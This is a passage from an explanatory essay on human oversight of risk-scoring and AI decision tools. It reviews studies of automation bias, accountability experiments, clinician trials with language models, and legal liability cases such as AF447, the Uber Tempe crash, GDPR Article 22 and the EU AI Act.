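Both experts agree with the tool 92% of the time. The second is three times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, which shows skill, but she still adds 40 errors.

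The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are in safety work. If all of the second expert's overrides changed "safe" to "dangerous", she caught 20 dangers and raised 60 false alarms. That is worthwhile if missing a danger is more than three times as bad as a false alarm. Ontario's staff may have reasoned this way when they raised so many ratings. But raising every rating by the same amount would leave the AUC unchanged, so the fall in the AUC suggests that assessors often raised the wrong people's ratings. An organisation worried about missed dangers can instead lower the tool's threshold for everybody.

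An expert can detect a tool's errors well enough to justify overruling it in two ways. She may know something relevant that the tool does not take into account, like the clinician who knew about the broken leg. Or she may see that the tool is misusing the information it has, as toxicologists do when they find that none of the compounds behind a prediction resembles the one they are assessing. If she has only the tool's information and the tool already makes the best possible use of it, her disagreement is not evidence that the tool is wrong.

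### A fault in a child-protection tool

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether experts notice a tool's errors in real work. Call workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from official records on the family. At the highest levels of risk, workers needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating. The county later discovered that some data had reached the tool incorrectly, often as zeros, so some families had received the wrong score.

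*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low, and about 30% otherwise. Investigators then opened cases for more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15% in the second. So the workers had picked out families that investigators also thought needed help.

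Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the time when the tool flagged a family for mandatory investigation, and 57% of the time when that flag was a mistake.

Workers took some account of the tool. Once it was in use, they investigated 71% of the families who should have received the mandatory flag, up from 58% before. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers had learned to make these decisions without a score and could still see the original records, which showed a family's history even if the tool had counted it as zero.

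This is good evidence that experts can catch a malfunction, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a tool that works. In this study, a score was "wrong" if it differed from the one the tool should have shown, but even the score it should have shown could be wrong about a child.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar tool while it was working properly. The tool predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. In a randomised trial with 4,681 children in an American county, teams of social workers could consult it for some families but not others. Teams consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where they could, and were free to disregard it.

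Children in the tool group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, and almost all of this benefit came from complicated cases. Teams with the tool had apparently become better at choosing which families to investigate. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited in the tool group, compared with 6% in the control group. Teams had not investigated more families overall or become more likely to investigate children with high scores. With the tool, they wrote more in their notes about who had custody and what had recently changed in the family, which may explain why they chose better.

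The teams met the condition for useful overrides unusually well. The tool's score was based only on past records, while the teams also had the new allegation. The tool predicted the risk of foster care, but the teams were deciding whether to investigate, and a child at high risk of foster care does not necessarily benefit from another investigation.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. The estimate is indirect because letting the tool decide some families' cases by itself would have been neither legal nor practical. The trial also measured the results of all the teams' decisions together, so it can't show how often individual overrides were right.

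### Are people and AI better together?

Laboratory experiments can include the tool-only group that the child-protection trial lacked. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments and compared each human-AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the pair did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Pairs did better than either partner alone when the human was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

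The condition for useful overrides helps to explain this, because the better the tool, the harder it is for an expert to improve on it. If a tool is right 70% of the time, an expert needs to be only 2.3 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, so the second expert in the example would help. She would need to be 99 times as likely if the tool were right 99% of the time.

Most of those experiments predate generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. A person and an AI working together did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from far fewer results, because few of the experiments had tested the AI alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI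 handled different parts of the task, but we can't tell from these comparisons whether dividing the work was the cause.

A hospital may find that its doctors are more accurate with AI than without it, but less accurate than the AI alone. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. They gave 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, difficult written cases. Doctors without AI included the correct diagnosis among their three suggestions in 37.2% of cases. Doctors who saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 after giving their own answer did so in 57.5% of cases, and GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%.

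Most of the shortfall came from doctors not accepting good advice. In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, but the doctor ended with the right diagnosis in only 85 of them. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after incorrect advice. That figure probably overstates how well the doctors resisted bad advice, because the 69 seem to be all of their correct first answers, and GPT-5 would have agreed with many of them. Even if it had disagreed with every one, the doctors would have kept at most 68 correct answers by rejecting its advice, fewer than the 93 they lost by not accepting it.

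Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Everett and colleagues with a smaller gap. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with AI, depending on how they worked with it, while the AI alone scored 90%.

Like the evaluation of MYCIN, these trials use prepared case descriptions. The doctor and the model get the same text, so the doctor can't notice a fact that the model lacks, such as the broken leg.

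*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) came a little closer to real practice. The researchers showed 50 doctors a video of an actor describing chest pain, together with an image of a heart trace. GPT-4 could not see either, so the researchers gave it a written summary that described a subtle abnormality in the trace, which some doctors seem to have missed. After consulting GPT-4, doctors who had seen a white male patient improved from 47% to 65%, and those who had seen a Black female patient from 63% to 80%. Goh and colleagues doubt that the description of the trace explains the improvement, because the patient's risk category would have been the same without it. But the model depended on a person to read the trace correctly, and a doctor who missed the abnormality would not have put it in the summary.

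## Does holding experts accountable make them check the tool?

An expert can improve on a good tool only if she finds what it missed. She will usually find nothing, so she needs a reason to keep looking, and accountability is supposed to give her one. If the toxicologist knows that an assessor may question her classification years later, she should check the data behind a prediction before she signs. Psychologists have tested whether people behave this way, but few of their experiments involved a tool, and even fewer involved professionals.

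### Why accountability might help or backfire

*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) describes three ways people respond when they expect to have to justify themselves. If they don't know what their audience thinks and have not yet taken a position, they think more flexibly and try to anticipate objections. If they know the audience's views, they take the easier course of shifting their own views towards them. If they have already committed to a position, they put their effort into defending it.

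A toxicologist could respond in any of these ways. If she doesn't know how the assessor will judge an alert, she has good reason to look up related compounds and consider how a critic would read them. Under the ICH guideline, two negative predictions are sufficient, so when both programs return "negative", agreeing with them is the easiest answer to defend. If she signed off an impurity five years ago and the new software returns "positive", she may mostly look for reasons to dismiss the new result.

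The easily defended answer is especially tempting when an expert uses a tool, because she can cite the approved procedure if she follows the tool and it is wrong, but has only her own reasons to offer if she wrongly overrules it. Accountability might therefore make experts check more, yet also encourage them to follow the tool despite seeing contrary evidence, a failure that Jovchevski and colleagues describe.

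Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied accountability since the 1980s, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of it do not improve judgement. He said accountability helps when people know before they decide that they will have to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to justify earlier statements or actions. Few workplaces meet all these conditions, since most experts know roughly what their managers and regulators want to hear. The National Academies, discussing intelligence analysts, add that accountability can change the views people express without changing how they think.

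### Experiments with automated aids

In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used their flight simulation with its fallible aid again, this time making some students accountable. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, explains that these students had to justify their strategies and results. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

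It therefore matters what people are accountable for. Holding a radiologist accountable only for how many scans she reads gives her no reason to search the areas that the tool left unmarked. Checking also took very little effort in this experiment. The students only had to glance at a gauge that they knew was always right, whereas a toxicologist may need hours to check a prediction and may still be unsure afterwards.

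Professionals responded differently. In an earlier experiment, airline pilots flew a simulated modern cockpit in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same link between feeling accountable and resisting automation bias in two groups.

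This link is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers did not randomly assign the feeling of accountability, and they looked for the pattern among the pilots only after the main comparison had failed. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case holding less conscientious pilots accountable would change little. Having checked might also have made pilots more willing to describe themselves as accountable afterwards.

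When the pilots explained their decisions, they also tended to "remember" signs that had not been there but that they would have expected to see if the automation had been right. This is a problem for any system that relies on asking experts for their reasons later, because an expert can honestly report a check that she never made. A record made at the time of the decision protects against this only if she writes down what she looked at as well as what she concluded.

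The next experiment was more encouraging. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with the help of an automated aid. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 80% for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable, apparently because they relied less on the worse aid. But people using an aid that is wrong 40% of the time get constant reminders to check it, which users of tools in safety-critical work seldom get.

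Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation (the 2000 experiment and the combat task). In both, a researcher was present as an authority figure, which can itself make people more compliant. Wilkins therefore had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and no authority figure present. He told half that someone would interview them afterwards and the other half that nobody was collecting data.

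*Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) reports that accountable players, who expected an interview, shared more resources with an AI partner in a game. Of the 11 things Wilkins measured, three differed significantly between the groups: the amount shared with the partner, the players' scores and the partner's score. Players' ratings of how prepared they were to justify their decisions did not differ significantly. The result shows that expecting an interview can change behaviour even when nobody is watching, but cooperating more with an AI is not the same as checking it. The comparison group may also have played carelessly because they thought the game didn't count.

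### Reminders and warnings

Software often comes with a notice that the user remains responsible for the decision. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested a similar notice on people shortlisting job applicants with a dashboard that showed applicants' data and an AI system's recommendations. Beforehand, some participants read general information about the system, some read that it could make errors, and some read that they were responsible for the decision.

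Participants who had read about errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly and had a higher opinion of their own decisions, while those who had read about their responsibility did neither. Across the experiment, people who checked more also chose better-suited applicants, but this may be because more careful people did both.

The warning probably worked better because it gave people a reason to expect that checking would find a problem. In the flight simulation too, students who had the two kinds of error explained to them followed about a third fewer wrong instructions. A reminder of responsibility gives them no such reason. It also isn't accountability in Bovens's sense, because it doesn't tell people that anyone will ask them for an explanation. Shortlisting applicants is not safety-critical, and a doctor might take a reminder more seriously, but most doctors already know they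 are responsible for their patients.

### The effort of disagreeing

An expert who checks the tool and finds a mistake then has to correct it, which usually takes more work than accepting the tool's output. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how much this extra work matters. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted. Participants had to decide whether each figure was correct, and half of them also had to type in the right figure when it was wrong.

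People who had to type a correction made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. But this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra work seems to have discouraged both good and bad corrections.

Whether that is harmful depends on how often the tool is wrong and how serious its mistakes are. Suppose that extra work makes experts miss 5 more of every 100 wrong outputs and needlessly reject 5 fewer of every 100 right ones. If a tool judges 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, the experts will miss 5 more errors and make 45 fewer needless changes, so their accuracy will improve by four percentage points. But suppose the 5 errors are missed dangers and the 45 needless changes would have been false alarms. The extra work then does net harm if a missed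 danger is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

In the name of accountability, many organisations make disagreeing with a tool more work than agreeing with it. A toxicologist who dismisses an alert has to write a justification, while one who accepts two negative results may need only a quick look. Each rule makes sense by itself, since assessors want to see the reasons for an override. Together, though, they mean that a high rate of agreement may partly reflect experts avoiding the paperwork of an override.

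Beck and colleagues offered half the participants in this experiment a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. They suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that participants were already trying their hardest. The errors that people missed support the second explanation. Participants caught 82% of figures with a spelling mistake, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, and wanting a bonus does not help a person who lacks that understanding.

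Other incentives may work better. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that a dynamic payment scheme reduced overreliance on AI advice and improved results, while static schemes led participants to pursue the reward rather than good decisions.

Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their accuracy better than age or sex did. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. These results do not show that organisations should hire sceptics to review their tools. Beck and colleagues scored participants on seven of the ten tables, and the AI's figure was wrong in four of those seven. Suspicion helps when more than half of a tool's outputs are wrong, but with a tool that is nearly always right, the same people might do more harm than good.

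### Answering for the process or for the result

An organisation can judge its experts by how they reached a decision or by whether it turned out well. Many psychologists have preferred the first, which they call process accountability, because people who answer only for results may become anxious, think less flexibly and stick to failing plans. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues pointed out in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) that most of the evidence for this view came from single laboratory sessions with stable tasks, where following good practice fairly reliably leads to good results.

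Chang and colleagues ran a much longer experiment as part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, more than a thousand forecasters estimated the probability of world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. There were 137 questions, and forecasters could revise their estimates until each question closed. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to be accountable for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. Being accountable for process meant applying a set of guidelines, such as considering how often similar events had happened before. Forecasters accountable only for accuracy received the same guidelines, but nobody assessed whether they used them.

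Forecasters who were held accountable were more accurate than those who were not. Those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over ten months. But those accountable for process shared their knowledge more effectively, which made the people who read it more accurate. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

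Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to produce worse forecasts because people who must follow guidelines tend to be cautious. If a forecast is wrong, they can still say they followed best practice. In safety work, best practice often includes using an approved tool, so an expert who answers only for following the procedure has an excuse for any error the tool makes.

The more accurate arrangement would be hard to copy in safety work, however. The forecasters learned the right answers within months and had many questions to learn from. A toxicologist can get similar feedback when a laboratory tests the impurity she assessed. A Spanish police officer mostly can't, because killings are so rare that nearly all the women she rates as low risk will survive whether or not she checked the rating. Her results would look excellent until one woman died, and then they would look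 terrible even if she had done everything right. She could best protect herself from blame by raising every rating she could, but that wouldn't protect the women once police had too many to guard.

Process accountability is therefore the main option for rare harms. Chang and colleagues describe forms of it ranging from rules that specify every step to open requests for a justification. An assessor who asks what evidence would have changed the expert's mind is also judging the process, and the expert cannot answer that question by saying "I used the approved program".

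### Feeling responsible without a real choice

A drone experiment by Faas and colleagues gave participants six, four, two or one permitted actions and up to seven seconds to choose in each emergency. The software greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, but until the last round it always left the right one available. Only participants with a single option were more accurate in the nine rounds before the final crash, and only they felt less responsible for it.

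Participants with two options were no more accurate than those with six, even though a guess between two should be right far more often. Perhaps the software had removed only actions that people would have rejected anyway. Participants with two options also felt about as responsible as those with six. A designer could therefore take away much of an expert's control without her feeling less responsible, so her feelings are a poor test of whether she has a meaningful choice. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", for example between a suitable action and an obviously unsuitable one.

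The single-option group felt less responsible, but did not shift that responsibility to the software's developer, whom all four groups rated about equally responsible. Participants who had a choice saw responsibility as shared between themselves, the AI and its developer. Cummings had suggested 20 years earlier that people may treat a computer as a team member and leave part of their responsibility to it, much as people make less effort in groups than alone.

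The experiment can't show whether feeling responsible makes people check the tool, because Faas and colleagues did not measure checking. Participants also gave their ratings only after a crash that no action could have prevented. For most of the single-option group, the crash was probably the first time the software had failed them, which may have made them more likely to blame it.

Operators can also have too little time to make a real choice. During the Iraq war, the American Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Cummings writes that its crews had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision. The prospect of an inquiry could hardly have made them check more in that time.

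### Students, online workers and professionals

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students and online workers. The one experiment with airline pilots found no significant effect of imposed accountability, possibly because pilots are already accountable. They can lose their licence and are responsible for their passengers' safety, so a researcher's request to justify a simulated flight adds very little accountability. Students in a laboratory normally answer to nobody, so the same request adds much more. If that is right, the student experiments overstate what organisations would gain from making professionals a little more accountable, but they may still show what would be lost if nobody held professionals to account.

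Professionals also face much heavier consequences than an awkward interview. Those consequences could make them check more carefully or choose whatever is easiest to defend, and the experiments give little indication of which is more likely. The experiments also don't show how long the effects last. All except the forecasting tournament tested people over short periods, while an expert may use the same tool for years without anyone questioning a decision.

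The findings about effort probably carry over to professionals better. Beck and colleagues' participants had typically completed more than 500 earlier online tasks and, like a reviewer with a long queue of cases, had good reason to work quickly. A specialist would catch more of the errors that require knowledge of the rules, but she also has limited time, and correcting a tool takes longer than agreeing with it.

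A hospital or regulator could test whether accountability makes its staff check the tool. It could tell a random half of them that a colleague would question them about some of their cases, plant a few wrong tool outputs among practice cases, and count how often each group opened the underlying evidence.

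## Who answers in law when an assisted judgement fails?

Courts and regulators impose the heaviest consequences professionals face for a bad judgement, such as damages, prosecution or the loss of a licence. These consequences can encourage experts to check a tool, but only if the people who face them could have prevented the harm. After an accident, however, blame often falls first on whoever was nearest to it.

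### The person nearest the failure

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title's term for cases in which people blame the operator of an automated system who had only limited control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that an operator can absorb blame in a similar way, which protects the technology at the operator's expense.

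Her main case is Air France Flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measured airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computer stopped preventing manoeuvres that could make the aircraft stall (lose lift because its wings meet the air too steeply). One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it.

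A stall warning sounded, but it stopped when the angle became extreme because the computer treated the readings as invalid. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback the system gave them. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the tubes, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Elish also points to the rules for certifying autopilots, under which an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under these rules, only the pilot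 can officially have failed if the handover goes wrong.

Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, and in this case the two eventually diverged. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. According to Gulf News' *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Rio-Paris crash*, the court found that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform crews properly, and that Air France had not trained its pilots adequately. The presiding judge said the lower court, which had acquitted both companies in 2023, had overlooked the causal chain within which the pilots acted. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, and both said they would appeal. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) points out that the ruling also contradicts the investigating judges, who had dismissed the case in 2019.

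So a court can look past the operator, but this took 17 years, and the fine is trivial for companies of that size.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits were against its manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the fault, and that months of inquiries had traced it to the software before the press reported it. An expert who accepts a wrong risk score is probably in a weaker position than those technicians, because somebody can nearly always say afterwards that she should have checked.

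### Tracing a failure beyond the user

Ryan and colleagues, a group of engineers, philosophers and lawyers mostly at the University of York, have developed a way to map everyone who contributed to a failure. They draw a diagram showing who is responsible for each decision, action or omission, and whether that responsibility is role, causal, moral or legal. The first version shows the tasks as planned. In the second, they mark each task that went wrong with a word such as "late" or "insufficient" and work out which other kinds of responsibility follow.

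They applied this to a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software kept changing its classification of her, and each time it lost the record of her path, so it could not predict the collision properly. Their model includes these failures:

| Who or what | Task | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver (the user) | Watch the road and intervene | She was distracted and intervened too late |
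| Uber as employer | Monitor the safety driver's attention | It underestimated how far drivers would come to trust the system |
| Uber as developer | Assess the risks of the driving system | Its assessment was inadequate, and staff felt unable to raise concerns |
| Driving software | Warn of a collision | The warning came late |
| Federal road safety regulator | Oversee testing | It left safety assessments voluntary |

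The legal outcome was much narrower than the diagram. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the woman's family without admitting liability. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish writes that Uber's software had disabled the car's original emergency braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed opportunity to test in court who should answer for such accidents.

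The diagrams can also show in advance where an expert may have to answer for someone else's omission. The York group's second example is a program that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of complications, such as a heart attack, within six months. Its training data had about 20 times as many records from less deprived patients as from more deprived ones. About 15% of the values were missing for the more deprived patients, compared with about 5% for the others. If the program wrongly rated a more deprived patient as low risk, the doctor could be liable for the treatment the patient didn't get.

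The group therefore gave the developer the extra task of compensating for the missing data and disclosing any remaining bias. A doctor who knows about the bias has a reason to question a "low" result for a deprived patient, and can cite the bias if she overrules the program. But she will also find it harder to plead ignorance if she accepts the result.

These diagrams do not show how much each failure contributed, which a court dividing damages would want to know. The group built the Tempe diagram from completed investigations and has not yet tried the method on a real system's safety case.

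### When is a decision automated?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

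Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply a tool's output without any real influence on the result. The guidelines require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) went further. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

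The EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the woman who was refused a loan could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA, the credit agency, would have had no duty to give her one and the bank generally would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

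The ruling makes it harder for the supplier of a score to disclaim responsibility on the grounds that a human makes the final decision. But the evidence of strong reliance was essentially the rate at which decisions agreed with the score. As with VioGén, that rate cannot distinguish deference from independent agreement. Verfassungsblog (2023) describes a clearer case, in which a bank automatically rejects everyone below a certain score. The bank's employees then have no influence on individual cases, although someone at the bank chose the threshold.

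The reasoning could apply well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies to AI systems that organisations use to prepare decisions. A hospital that relied heavily on an outside company's risk score might face the same question. Police risk assessments fall under a separate EU directive with a similar rule. Neither law would apply to a judgement about a drug impurity, which involves no personal data.

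The European Commission has since proposed changes to Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, describes the changes as weakening the article and reports that a draft compromise between member states left them out.

### Rules that require a capable reviewer

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that help police assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, so the Act might cover VioGén, though it is debatable whether a weighted sum of answers counts as AI.

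Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

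Together, the two articles cover several of the failures in the Tempe diagram. An employer that gives a reviewer no training or no power to disagree would be breaking the law, even if the reviewer had signed every decision. However, neither article specifies how many of the tool's errors a reviewer has to catch. Awareness of automation bias may not help much by itself, since explaining it to students in Skitka's flight simulation did not reduce their omission errors.

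These duties do not apply yet. Steptoe's *The European Commission Published Its Proposed Reform of the EU Data Protection* gives their original starting date as August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

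In the United States, under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so the FDA does not review it before it goes on sale. Among other conditions, clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so the exemption does not cover the mammography tools that misled radiologists in experiments.

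The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. It recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in validation. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the clinician would not have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The 2022 version expected exempt software to offer a list of options. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

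MYCIN's displayed rules would fit this exemption well, but a language model's written reasons may not be what produced its recommendation. The exemption also depends on what a clinician could review, whether or not she reviews it. If she doesn't, an error may go unnoticed, because the regulator has not checked the software either.

### Duties an employer cannot hand over

Under workplace safety law, an employer's duty largely does not depend on how much a human contributed to a judgement. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to protect workers from serious recognised hazards. According to a guide for manufacturers in the National Law Review, employers cannot hand this duty to a vendor or an algorithm, even if they bought the AI system to prevent injuries.

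The same applies to more detailed safety rules. A camera can detect a hand entering a dangerous part of a machine, but the employer must still fit a physical guard, and a person must verify that it is in place. Sensors can detect hazardous substances in the air, but people must still carry out medical evaluations and check that workers' respirators fit. AI can detect that a machine is missing the lock that keeps it switched off during repairs, but it cannot replace the periodic inspections or the training.

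An employer can be liable whether its safety officer ignored a correct alert or trusted a system that failed to give one. To prove a violation, the government generally has to show that the employer knew about the hazard or could have known with reasonable diligence. It could use a log of unread alerts as evidence of this.

British law also puts much of the burden on organisations. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) explains that the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 allows criminal penalties for organisational failures and makes it important to assess risks in advance. Someone who diligently follows recognised good practice can argue that she took reasonable care. But there is little agreement about good practice for AI, so an expert can't be sure which precautions will protect her.

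Developers may soon find it harder to leave liability with the user. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but will still have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm. That may be difficult if the tool was right 95% of the time, its instructions told users to check the output, and a doctor did not do so.

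### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Courts usually judge a doctor by whether a reasonable doctor would have acted the same way. Juries often decide this in American malpractice trials, so researchers have tested how ordinary people react to doctors who follow or reject a tool's advice.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not improve their judgement of the doctor in the same way.

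Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 adults about a radiologist who had missed either a bleed in the brain or a lung cancer. They varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the problem. These are the shares of participants who sided with the patient suing the radiologist:

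| Situation | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it, but the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

A radiologist who overruled a correct AI warning did much worse than one who had no AI. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, the radiologist did about as well as one without AI, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

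The risk of being sued gives radiologists a reason to accept the tool's warnings, even ones they think are false. If a radiologist calls a healthy patient back for another scan, the patient suffers some anxiety and perhaps unnecessary radiation, but is unlikely to sue. If she dismisses the warning and is wrong, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the tool's mark on the image. She gets no comparable credit for dismissing false alarms, because those patients never go to court.

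The incentive is weaker when the AI finds nothing. A radiologist who misses a cancer that the AI also missed is about as likely to lose a lawsuit as one who had no AI, so she still has a legal reason to search the rest of the image. But the British breast-screening readers did badly in such cases, so fear of being sued may not be enough to make up for a lack of prompting.

Disclosing how often a tool is wrong may reduce the pressure to defer to it. When Bernstein and colleagues told participants how often the AI's warnings were false, fewer sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case. Hospital records of a tool's false alarms could therefore help a doctor defend a reasonable override.

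Both experiments used short written stories and online participants. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. But a doctor's choices depend on what she expects a jury to do, so even an exaggerated fear of liability for overruling the tool could affect patients.

### Do oversight rules make bad tools acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that they can do harm. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when a tool is wrong. The promise of human oversight nevertheless makes flawed tools look acceptable, and lets agencies and vendors blame the person overseeing the tool when something goes wrong. Green wants agencies to show that a tool suits the decision and give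 evidence that their proposed oversight works, then let the public review this case before they adopt the tool.

The first part of his argument is too strong as a general claim. The child-protection workers in Allegheny County and in Grimon and Mills's trial made up for some of their tools' errors. Unlike many reviewers, however, they had information beyond the score and were free to disagree with it.

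The claim that oversight legitimises bad tools is harder to test, because we rarely know whether an agency would have rejected a tool without a promise of human supervision. VioGén is at least consistent with the claim, since the ministry promises human control without good evidence of how officers use the ratings.

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight can work if the person overseeing the tool has enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The first two closely match philosophers' conditions for moral responsibility. The Patriot missile crews had the power to stop a launch but hardly any chance to find out whether they should.

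The EU's data protection supervisor draws on this work in TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper agrees with much of Green's diagnosis and lists several flawed assumptions, including the belief that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it. But it recommends better oversight, including enough time for each review, real authority to override, regular audits, and checks on samples of decisions.

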